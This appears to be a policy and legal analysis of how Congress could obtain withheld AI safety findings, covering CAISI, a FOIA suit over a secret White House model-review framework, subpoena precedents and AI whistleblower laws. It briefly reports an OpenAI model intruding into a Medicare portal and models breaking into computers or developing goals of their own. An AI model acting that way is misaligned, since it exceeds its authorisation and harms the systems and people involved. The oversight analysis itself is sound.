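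Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August with four questions to be answered by 1 September. The first was why the administration had blocked CAISI from publishing its assessments, removed the documents about its testing agreements and ousted two directors. The directors were Collin Burns, who lasted four days in April, and Fall, who resigned in July after three months.

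Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to test for both and publish the evaluations "as appropriate", which gives officials wide discretion to withhold them.

None of these letters could compel an answer. The five senators had allowed for a classified annex, so the administration could answer some of their questions without making the answers public.

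### The freedom-of-information suit

The administration finished the voluntary framework around 1 August but did not publish it. An unnamed White House official told Axios that the material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's court filing describes the framework using news reports, which relied on people briefed at White House meetings. The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, and excludes open ones. During the review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs access to it, and even the company's employees have restricted access.

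On 7 August Protect Democracy requested the text of the framework, its legal basis and the names of participating companies from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find and fix software flaws. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group sued on 1 September and asked the court to order a response by the end of the month.

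On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint report that it and the government filed with the court. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied in a letter on behalf of all four defendants, saying it had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and would release none of them. The details below come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises the letter and its list of documents.

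| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

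The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. If the agreement covered only what the government would search for, the government could withhold everything it found without violating it.

The national security claim is open to challenge. The exemption covers only properly classified information, but the executive order calls for classifying the benchmarking process, not the framework. The White House official had also implied in August that the framework was unclassified, though officials may have classified some of it later. A judge could also ask whether every line of a seven-page document is too sensitive to release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims among the documents it reviewed.

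The earliest message about trusted partners in the list of withheld records is dated 25 June, more than a month before the government finished the framework. Officials were therefore deciding who could use new models before they had settled the written rules.

A victory in the suit would reveal how the government reviews models but not what it has found, because the suit does not ask for test results. The government's refusal also does not determine what Congress may see. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act limit what agencies must release to the public, and the Act explicitly states that it does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress.

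### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that staff at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics of the arrangement feared that officials might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the AI industry, according to Broadband Breakfast. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The Associated Press story does not identify any finding that officials changed.

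The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. It said instead that Trump had set up his Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science and technology advisers. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter to justify discretion and secrecy.

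The new arrangement could also make it harder for Congress to get the centre's findings. Presidents sometimes claim executive privilege, a right to withhold certain executive branch communications from Congress and the courts. The claim is usually stronger for advice to the president than for a technical report written in a department. If the centre sent its findings only to White House advisers, an administration could argue that the findings were part of that advice. The administration has already cited the confidentiality of presidential communications among its reasons for withholding records from Protect Democracy.

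A committee could reduce this problem by requesting the original test results from the Commerce Department, since facts about a model's performance do not become advice just because someone later includes them in a memo to the president.

### Not published, or withheld from Congress?

There is strong evidence that the administration did not publish its findings. Several news outlets reported the halt at CAISI, the government confirmed in writing that it was withholding the framework, and the Commerce Department did not disclose the basis of the June directive at the time.

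The evidence that it withheld findings from Congress is much weaker. The letters show that some members lacked basic information about the process, but most of their questions were about rules, powers and responsibilities. Members did not use any of the letters to request the results of a particular unpublished test, so leaving a letter unanswered would not amount to refusing to hand over results. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* describes Congress as "also in the dark", and Allen writes that the process had "no oversight from Congress". Neither gives an example of a committee asking for a result and being refused, and Allen was writing for the organisation that had sued.

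The committees that handle classified information might also have been told more than the members who wrote letters. A classified briefing to a few leaders could leave most of Congress uninformed, as the briefings on the CIA's detention programme did. Proof that information was withheld may emerge only years later, as it did in that case.

A more precise request would help settle the question. A committee could ask for a list of every model the government has tested since June, with the date and result of each test and who received the result. The administration would then have to provide the list, explain why it would not, or leave a specific request unanswered.

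### The Pentagon's testing office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether new weapons work, sends Congress an annual report and must by law publish it online. CAISI has no such duty. In 2026 the director's office removed all its public reports from its website, including some that had been available for years, according to Military Times. Readers now need an access card issued by the Defense Department to read them.

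A department official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to combine the reports into detailed profiles of US military weaknesses. That risk is plausible, because a collection of reports can reveal more than any single one. It gives Congress a reason to change the duty to publish, but it doesn't justify the office ignoring that duty.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth explain by 26 August why the reports had been removed from public view. They wrote that the public reports help ensure that the military fixes critical faults before they injure or kill service members. The separate duty to send the reports to Congress remained, so legislators could still rely on them when deciding which weapons to fund. CAISI's halt in publication was potentially more damaging to Congress, because neither the testing agreements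 nor the June order provided another way for its findings to reach legislators.

Even with a reporting duty in place, Congress could learn less from each annual report if the testing office can do less testing. Hegseth had already ordered cuts to the office, which lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. In June the Government Accountability Office warned that the military's rush to field new weapons would outpace the office's ability to find problems beforehand.

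Defence authorization acts also require the Pentagon to report to Congress on autonomous weapons. Those reports cover weapons that the military approves and uses, so they would not normally include CAISI's tests of a commercial model.

In late June the House Science Committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which, Transformer reports, would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million. A statutory role would make it harder for a president to sideline the centre, but would not in itself entitle Congress to its findings. For that, the law would also have to require the centre to send its findings to named committees by a fixed deadline, in classified form where necessary.

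## Subpoenas compared: the Justice Department and Backpage

A congressional committee that gets no answer to a letter can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. The Justice Department resisted a House committee's subpoena about Operation Fast and Furious, a botched investigation of gun trafficking, and the committee waited more than four years for a court to order the release of the disputed records. A Senate subcommittee got a court order against the head of Backpage, a classified advertising website, ten months after its subpoena. OpenAI or Anthropic would be in roughly Backpage's legal position, while CAISI would be in the Justice Department's because it is part of the Commerce Department.

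### From a letter to a court order

Any member of Congress can write to a company or an agency, but members need the support of a committee, and eventually of a full chamber, to compel an answer.

| Step | Who controls it | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | A voluntary answer |
| Subpoena | The committee's majority, often through its chair | A legal duty to produce documents or testify |
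| Contempt vote | The committee, then the full House or Senate | A referral to the federal prosecutor in Washington |
| Prosecution | The Justice Department | Punishment for refusing |
| Civil suit | The full House or a small group of its leaders; in the Senate, the committee and then the full chamber | A court order to comply |

A criminal conviction may not produce the documents. *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* (Garvey, 2017) explains that a witness who complies after being convicted is still guilty. A civil suit puts more pressure on the witness to comply, because a court can jail someone until they obey its order. Each chamber can also detain a witness itself, but neither has used that power for decades.

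Opponents can filibuster a Senate resolution to sue, according to *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*, a guide from Co-Equal, a group that supports congressional oversight. The resolution may therefore need 60 of the 100 votes. Once it passes, section 288d of Title 2 of the U.S. Code requires the Senate's lawyers to bring the case.

A member of the minority party acting alone can write letters, question witnesses at hearings and ask the Government Accountability Office to investigate. A federal statute also lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five members of its Senate counterpart, request information from an executive agency. The courts have not settled whether those members can enforce a request, and the statute does not apply to companies.

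Some Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026, when their party was in the minority. The party won both chambers in November and will control the subpoena power in the next Congress, according to NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026). Punchbowl News, quoted in Common Dreams' *Incoming House Oversight Chair Has Two Words for 'Trump Crime Family'*, expects Democrats to want to question Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about their products.

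### Operation Fast and Furious

Agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), part of the Justice Department, allegedly let suspected traffickers buy large numbers of guns to see where the guns went. Some reached criminals in Mexico. In December 2010, two of the guns reportedly turned up at the scene of a shootout in which US Border Patrol agent Brian Terry died. Whistleblowers at ATF came forward, and Congress began to investigate.

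On 4 February 2011 the Justice Department denied in a letter to Congress that ATF had knowingly let guns go to Mexico. Representative Darrell Issa, who chaired the House Oversight Committee, asked for documents in March and subpoenaed them when the department missed his deadline. In October the committee issued a second, wider subpoena. Attorney General Eric Holder admitted the next month that the February letter was inaccurate. In December the department withdrew the letter and released nearly 1,400 pages about how officials came to write it.

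The remaining dispute was over records created after 4 February, in which officials discussed how to answer Congress and the press. The department argued that officials would be less candid if Congress could read such discussions. On 20 June 2012, the morning of the committee's contempt vote, President Obama claimed executive privilege over these records. The committee called the claim "transparently invalid" and voted 23 to 17 to hold Holder in contempt.

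The full House voted 255 to 67 on 28 June to find Holder in criminal contempt and refer him for prosecution, and 258 to 95 to authorise a civil suit. Holder's deputy told the Speaker the same day that Holder's response to the subpoena was not a crime and that the department would therefore not prosecute.

The committee sued in August 2012. The department argued that judges should stay out of a dispute between the other two branches, and Judge Amy Berman Jackson did not reject that argument until September 2013. In August 2014 she ruled that the department could claim privilege for internal deliberations but had to justify the claim record by record. In January 2016 she ordered it to hand over the deliberative records, because an inspector general's investigation had already made their substance public. She left the two sides to negotiate over records that the department had withheld for other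 reasons, such as protecting law enforcement information.

The department handed over the deliberative records, and the committee appealed to get more. In 2018 the two sides agreed to settle if Jackson vacated her 2014 and 2016 orders. She refused, writing that the only real change since the appeal was the political leadership of the Justice Department (excerpted in Bean, *Fast and Furious Case Key Excerpts from 2018 District Court Opinion*, 2020). The two sides reached a second settlement in April 2019, seven and a half years after the October subpoena, and agreed that Jackson's rulings would not bind them in later disputes. The department had still not given Congress some of the information, according to CNN's *Settlement in Fast and Furious executive privilege lawsuit* (2019).

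### Backpage

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began to study online sex trafficking in April 2015 and wanted to know how Backpage screened the advertisements in its adult section. According to Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer*, Backpage's general counsel left several important questions unanswered in an interview. In July the subcommittee subpoenaed 41 categories of documents, and Backpage objected to the whole request. On 1 October the subcommittee replaced that subpoena with one for eight categories, addressed to Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, and due on 23 October.

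In November Backpage sent more than 16,800 pages, but about 16,300 of them were its replies to subpoenas from law enforcement. For the three most important requests, which concerned its screening, it had produced 65 pages, 21 of them already public. It said it had not searched all its files and that the Constitution protected it from having to. Ferrer did not attend a hearing on 19 November.

On 17 March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to bring a civil suit to enforce the three requests. It did not hold Ferrer in contempt or refer him for prosecution. The Senate's lawyers filed the case on 29 March, and on 5 August Collyer ordered Ferrer to comply within ten days.

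Ferrer asked three courts to delay the order. On 13 September, the day the Supreme Court denied his request, he produced about 110,000 pages, according to *Backpage.com Case Key Excerpts from 2017 Appeals Court Opinion* (Bean, 2020). He produced the rest in late November, except for documents he claimed were privileged, which the subcommittee never received. The subcommittee published its final report in January 2017 and closed the investigation.

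### Why Backpage's documents came sooner

| | Justice Department | Backpage |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | October 2011 | 1 October 2015 |
| Vote to sue | 258–95 in the House | 96–0 in the Senate |
| Suit filed | 13 August 2012 | 29 March 2016 |
| Order to hand over the disputed records | 19 January 2016 | 5 August 2016 |
| From suit to order | About 3 years 5 months | About 4 months |
| Outcome | Settlement in 2019, with some information still withheld | Most documents produced by late November 2016 |

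The Justice Department was at least as cooperative as Backpage, and had released far more relevant material than Backpage did before the House sued. But the department had legal protections that a company lacks.

One was executive privilege. The kind Obama claimed covers advice and discussion leading up to a government decision, but generally not purely factual material such as a model's test score. A committee can overcome the privilege by showing a strong enough need. But Jackson ordered the release partly because the substance was already public, an argument that a committee seeking an unpublished assessment could not make.

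Holder was also safe from prosecution. The contempt statute requires the federal prosecutor to put a case to a grand jury, but prosecutors work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. They have repeatedly declined to charge officials who withheld information because the president had claimed privilege. A company executive cannot rely on that practice, though an administration could still decline to prosecute an executive it favoured.

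The Senate could also enforce its subpoena against Ferrer under Section 1365 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, which lets the federal court in Washington enforce Senate subpoenas but not rewrite or cancel them. The statute excludes federal executive officials acting in their official capacity, unless their objection is personal, such as a fear of incriminating themselves. A Senate committee could therefore use it to get test results from Altman but not from the Commerce Secretary. The statute refers to "any natural person", so the committee would be wise to name a company executive in its subpoena, as in Ferrer's case.

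The House has no equivalent statute. It argues that the Constitution lets it sue, and Jackson agreed, as another judge had in 2008. But in 2020 an appeals panel ruled that the House needed a statute to enforce a subpoena against Donald McGahn, President Trump's former White House counsel. The court cancelled that ruling after McGahn agreed to testify, and Co-Equal concludes that the question remains open. If a House committee sued an AI company, the company could also argue that the House needs a statute.

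House subpoenas also expire when a Congress ends, every two years. In 2008 a committee won its case against Harriet Miers, an earlier White House counsel, but could not enforce the ruling before that Congress ended. A suit under the Senate statute can continue into the next Congress if the committee confirms that it still wants the information.

A Senate committee therefore has a surer way to get an AI company's records, as long as enough senators support it. No senator voted to protect Backpage, but an AI company might have enough allies in the Senate to block a suit.

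### What a company can still plead

**Legislative purpose.** A company can argue that a committee wants its documents for some purpose other than making law. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court held that Congress needs the power to compel evidence in order to legislate, partly because "information which is volunteered is not always accurate or complete". Courts usually presume that an investigation has a proper purpose, but they have held that a committee may not conduct its own trial. Ferrer argued that the subcommittee really wanted to punish Backpage. Collyer replied that the motives of individual members did not matter if the inquiry could help Congress legislate.

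In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), House committees had subpoenaed banks and an accounting firm for President Trump's financial records, and the Supreme Court told judges to examine the subpoenas' purpose more closely. It did so because the records belonged to a sitting president, so an AI company could not expect the same scrutiny of a subpoena for its test results. A committee could also easily explain why it wanted those results, since bills on AI reporting are already before Congress.

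**Constitutional rights.** The First Amendment limits congressional investigations, but a court weighs the burden on speech against the committee's need. Collyer found no First Amendment right to refuse to search for documents. A First Amendment objection would probably be even weaker for logs of a model breaking into a computer, because Backpage could at least claim to be making editorial decisions about what to publish.

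The Fifth Amendment protects individuals, but not companies, from having to incriminate themselves. In 2014 the House held Lois Lerner, a former tax official, in contempt for refusing to answer questions. The federal prosecutor declined to charge her because he concluded that the Fifth Amendment gave her a complete defence. If Congress made executives criminally liable for what their agents do, more of them might refuse to testify. Congress could grant them immunity, but that could spoil a later prosecution, as it did in Iran-Contra.

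**Attorney-client privilege.** Congressional committees have long treated this privilege as theirs to accept or reject, because it comes from judge-made law, not the Constitution. In deciding, they weigh their need for a document against the harm to the witness and consider whether they could get the information elsewhere. Garvey reported in 2017 that no court had directly decided whether committees may reject the privilege. In *Mazars*, the Supreme Court remarked that people who receive congressional subpoenas keep it, which strengthens a company's position.

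A company still has to claim the privilege properly. The subcommittee had told Ferrer to list any documents he was withholding and explain why, but he did not raise attorney-client privilege until September 2016. *Backpage.com Case Key Excerpts from 2016 District Court Opinions* (Bean, 2020) records Collyer's ruling that he had lost the privilege. The appeals court nevertheless let him withhold those documents while he appealed, and the subcommittee's investigation closed before the court ruled. The court later cancelled Collyer's orders at Ferrer's request, so they have little value as precedent. An AI company could try to withhold documents in the same way by having its lawyers run the investigation into an incident.

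A company can't refuse to answer Congress solely because the information is a trade secret. Committees usually negotiate over such material, for example by accepting redactions or reading documents in private. The October subpoena required Backpage to remove information that identified its users, and a committee could similarly let an AI company leave out model weights or the code for an attack.

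A company has good reason to settle such terms before handing over documents. Ferrer asked the appeals court to make the subcommittee return his documents or stop distributing them. The court held that it had no power to do so, because the Constitution protects Congress's use of material in its possession. It left open whether a judge could stop members from circulating documents that had nothing to do with their legislative work. An AI company that handed over details of an unpatched software flaw would depend largely on the committee to keep them secret.

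### When an agency holds the company's findings

When a company has already given its findings to an agency, a congressional committee can ask either of them for the findings. The company is usually the easier target because it cannot claim executive privilege for its own test results. The confidentiality rules for Commerce's industry surveys restrict what officials may disclose, but they do not appear to stop a company from giving its own records to Congress.

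The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may soon hold a large collection of such records. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for documents about their safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The FTC's subpoenas bring evidence to the FTC, and a congressional committee that wants testimony has to call the witnesses itself. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* therefore seems mistaken when it suggests that the FTC could compel the companies to testify before Congress.

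Federal law lets the FTC give confidential company information to a congressional committee, as long as it tells the company about the request. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), the courts refused to stop the FTC from giving a House subcommittee an oil company's estimates of its gas reserves, which the company considered trade secrets.

OpenAI also could not refuse to answer a committee on the ground that the FTC is investigating it or California is suing it. In *Sinclair v. United States* (1929), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an oil executive who had told a Senate committee that he would save his evidence for the courts.

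Classified findings are harder to get. An agency cannot normally classify a company's private research just because the company asks, because the government must own, produce or control any information it classifies. But the agency could classify its own test of the company's model, or work it commissioned. Members of Congress can receive classified material, although their staff need security clearances. The company might still hesitate to give them such material if the agency objected.

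The closest precedent is from 1976, when a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked for help with wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it, citing national security. The appeals court would not accept that either Congress or the president had absolute authority over the letters, and it pushed them to compromise. A committee can therefore subpoena a company directly, but it may face the same kind of delay as in Fast and Furious if the government objects on security grounds.

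### Knowing what to ask for

Both investigations depended on information from other sources. ATF whistleblowers contradicted the Justice Department's denial before Issa sent his first subpoena. The Senate subcommittee had received some relevant emails from other people, so it knew that Backpage was withholding them. There was no such source for OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal, and a committee would have had little reason to ask about it before OpenAI wrote to the Australian government.

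A committee could try to get round this by demanding every capability test a company has run. The company would then object that the request was too broad, as Backpage did to the list of 41 categories, or hide the important results among thousands of routine ones. Lawyers also advise companies not to volunteer more than they need to. National Law Review's *The Blue Tsunami* (2026), which expects AI companies to be among the new majority's targets, recommends answering a committee's questions accurately and completely but leaving out unnecessary information that could create further risk.

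A subpoena cannot obtain records that do not exist. Backpage told the subcommittee that, because it kept no written policy, the only way to find out how it currently screened advertisements was to read hundreds of employees' emails. An AI developer that tested a model informally and wrote little down could leave a committee with a similar problem.

A standing reporting duty requires a company to report a finding even if no one in Congress suspects there is one. Reporting is also likely to be much faster than a subpoena. Representative Moran's bill would give a developer seven days, while Ferrer took 348 days to produce the first large batch of documents. If a committee had subpoenaed OpenAI on the day the company announced its concerns about Astra and had to wait as long, the documents would have arrived in July 2027, more than ten months after the model's release. A committee would still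 need subpoenas to get the logs and emails behind a report, but it could use the report to decide which ones to request.

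## Employees who report what an agency or company withholds

When an agency or company withholds a dangerous finding, an overseer may hear of it only from an employee, because nobody outside knows what to ask for. Whistleblowers alerted Congress to Fast and Furious, while the EPA got DuPont's blood results from a lawyer suing the company. An employee of an AI company who went to a federal agency or to Congress would have little protection under federal law, which generally covers private-sector workers only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). A company can build a dangerous model without breaking any law, so the employee may have no such wrongdoing to report.

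### The 2019 complaint about a call with Ukraine

US intelligence employees have a legal route to Congress, but the executive branch blocked it in 2019. An employee reports an "urgent concern" to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, an internal watchdog. If the inspector general finds the complaint credible, he or she sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees, according to Causes' *DOJ Explains Why it Withheld the Whistleblower Complaint Congress Just Received*.

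The 2019 complaint concerned a phone call in which President Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August, so Maguire had until 2 September to forward it. He asked the Justice Department for advice instead (Talking Points Memo, *Inspectors General Bash DOJ Handling Of Ukraine Whistleblower’s Complaint*).

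The department's answer, dated 3 September, was the Office of Legal Counsel's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019). It concluded that Maguire did not have to forward the complaint, because an urgent concern had to relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the director's authority. In the office's view, a president's conversation with a foreign leader did not. In a later letter, the Office of Legal Counsel (2019) added that the president is not part of the intelligence community as Congress defined it, and that the employee seemed to have relied on White House officials and press accounts, not on any intelligence operation.

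The opinion bound the executive branch, though it was not a court ruling. CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general, protested that the opinion had "effectively overruled" the inspector general's decision, and asked the department to withdraw or modify the opinion.

The committees learned of the complaint from the inspector general, who wrote to them without revealing its contents. They received the complaint itself in late September, about three weeks late.

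The law failed because a complaint about the president could reach Congress only through the director, who answered to him. Neither the employee nor the inspector general could challenge the director's decision in court. The Justice Department's reading of "urgent concern" was defensible, because Congress had tied the term to intelligence activities. Congress has since widened the definition to cover intelligence activities anywhere in the federal government, and has given the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern. A law on AI findings could avoid the same failure by letting the official who checks a complaint send it directly to a committee.

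### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies have no inspector general, and their employees may have signed contracts that discourage them from speaking. In 2024 it became public that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. After press coverage, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise.

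In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from contacting federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding such contact. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, wrote to Sam Altman that year about the company's allegedly illegal non-disclosure agreements, according to Grassley's office.

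OpenAI's concession gave former employees more freedom to criticize the company than to disclose its secrets. A former employee who is free to call the company reckless may still have a duty not to reveal an unpublished test result, which an overseer needs more than the criticism.

California and the EU now give AI employees some protection, and Congress is considering a federal law.

| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
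|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | People with a professional connection to the developer | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond properly to a serious danger |
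| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities or managers | The AI Office | Regulators, law enforcement, any member or committee of Congress, or managers |
| Protection from retaliation | Since January 2026 | Since 2 August 2026 | None until Congress passes it |

### California's protections

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing covered employees for a disclosure or using contracts to prevent one. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, it protects employees who warn about catastrophic risk only if their job involves safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who found an alarming result would not have that protection, although California law protects employees in general when they report a breach of the law.

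The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) sets the same high threshold for catastrophic risk as the rest of SB 53, but the harm need not have happened. The law could therefore have protected a member of the team testing Astra who took the August result to the attorney general, if the result reasonably seemed to pose a danger on that scale. OpenAI itself had no duty to report the result as an incident.

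State legislators are not among the law's recipients, so they depend on the attorney general to forward an employee's report.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, and employees need only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation. At least quarterly, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Under the law's text on FindLaw, companies can inform staff of these rights through a yearly written notice that each covered employee acknowledges.

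Different standards for reporting inside and outside the company could confuse a nervous employee. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* reports that Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, would prefer a good-faith standard for both.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and recover legal fees if they win. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

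### The EU's reporting channel

The EU's AI Office takes reports about developers of general-purpose models through an online form, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Whistleblowers can use it anonymously, unlike the office's two other complaint routes, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. They can also answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

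eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the EU's AI Office acknowledges a report within seven working days and decides within 14 whether it can handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, the office tells the whistleblower what it has done. California has no equivalent timetable.

Until August 2026, whistleblowers had to rely mainly on this confidentiality. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which bans retaliation, now covers reports of AI Act breaches.

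The EU protects more people than California does, but only if they report a breach of the law rather than just a danger. A company that ignores a danger may be breaking the law anyway, because the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. But the Act may not cover a model still in testing, so an employee who reports a danger from one could be unprotected. An employee in San Francisco might also struggle to use the Directive, because it takes effect through the national laws of EU countries.

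### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. It would protect disclosures to any member or committee of Congress, so an employee of an AI company could go to Congress directly. The intelligence employee in 2019 had to rely on an agency to pass the information on.

The U.S. Senate text of the bill also covers dangers that break no law, but for these it protects only reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger need not reach SB 53's catastrophic threshold. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about the company's response. They argue that whistleblowers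 would have to show both that the danger exists and that the response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

The bill's wording about the company's response is a problem for early warnings, because an employee who reported a result like Astra's on the night it came in could hardly show that the company had responded badly. The "reasonably believes" standard helps, since the employee can be mistaken about the response and still be protected, but deleting the wording about the response would be simpler.

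Employees who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If they had no final decision after 180 days, they could generally take the case to a federal jury. Those who won would get their jobs back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force an employee into arbitration first.

The bill does not explicitly cover lost equity, which Kokotajlo stood to lose. It also leaves out breaches of state law, so an employee who told Congress that a company was violating SB 53 would need another ground for protection. It does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation by the developer whose model they test, because the developer is not their employer. If OpenAI had retaliated against METR's researchers for telling Congress what they saw during their six days at the company, the bill would probably have given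 them no claim.

Congress had not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by November 2026. The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee, and 22 groups sent the committee's chairman a letter of support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill.

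In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The defence bill was also unresolved, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls its future uncertain. If neither passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

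### Leaks and mistaken alarms

An employee's disclosure can leak trade secrets or the details of an attack, just as an official report can. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, quotes a company spokesperson as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Representative Greg Casar replied that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers.

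OpenAI did not identify the information or the organisation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the disclosure was dangerous. SB 53 and the federal bill would probably not have protected the researchers, because neither lists a private safety group as a recipient of protected disclosures. Twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

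Limiting who can receive reports is a safeguard against leaks. The federal bill also protects only "lawful" acts, so it would not excuse someone who broke the law by revealing classified information. But it would let an employee send details of an unrepaired flaw to any of the more than 500 members of Congress, many of whom have no technical staff or secure place to store such information. A single office equipped to receive it would be safer.

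Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when a danger is serious and imminent. It is reasonable to protect a warning that a danger exists, but not instructions on how to exploit it.

Employees can also be wrong. A tester may see one alarming result and miss the later test that explained it. False alarms would take up companies' time and could make a serious report harder to spot. Requiring a reasonable belief filters out some of them, and an agency could screen the rest, as the inspector general does for intelligence complaints. The agency would need experts to do this. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that California's attorney general must be able to understand and test a claim that a model could help make biological weapons. The office has said it is hiring an AI expert.

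It can be just as hard to establish why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a disclosure, unless the company proves otherwise. This would help when only the company knows its reasons, but an employee who expected to be fired could file a report to gain protection.

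### Employees who spoke up in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and explained why on X. His statement drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with differing views on AI to support the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). On 5 October he told the New York City Council that companies do not know how to stop AI models from developing goals of their own, and called for frontier AI development to slow down.

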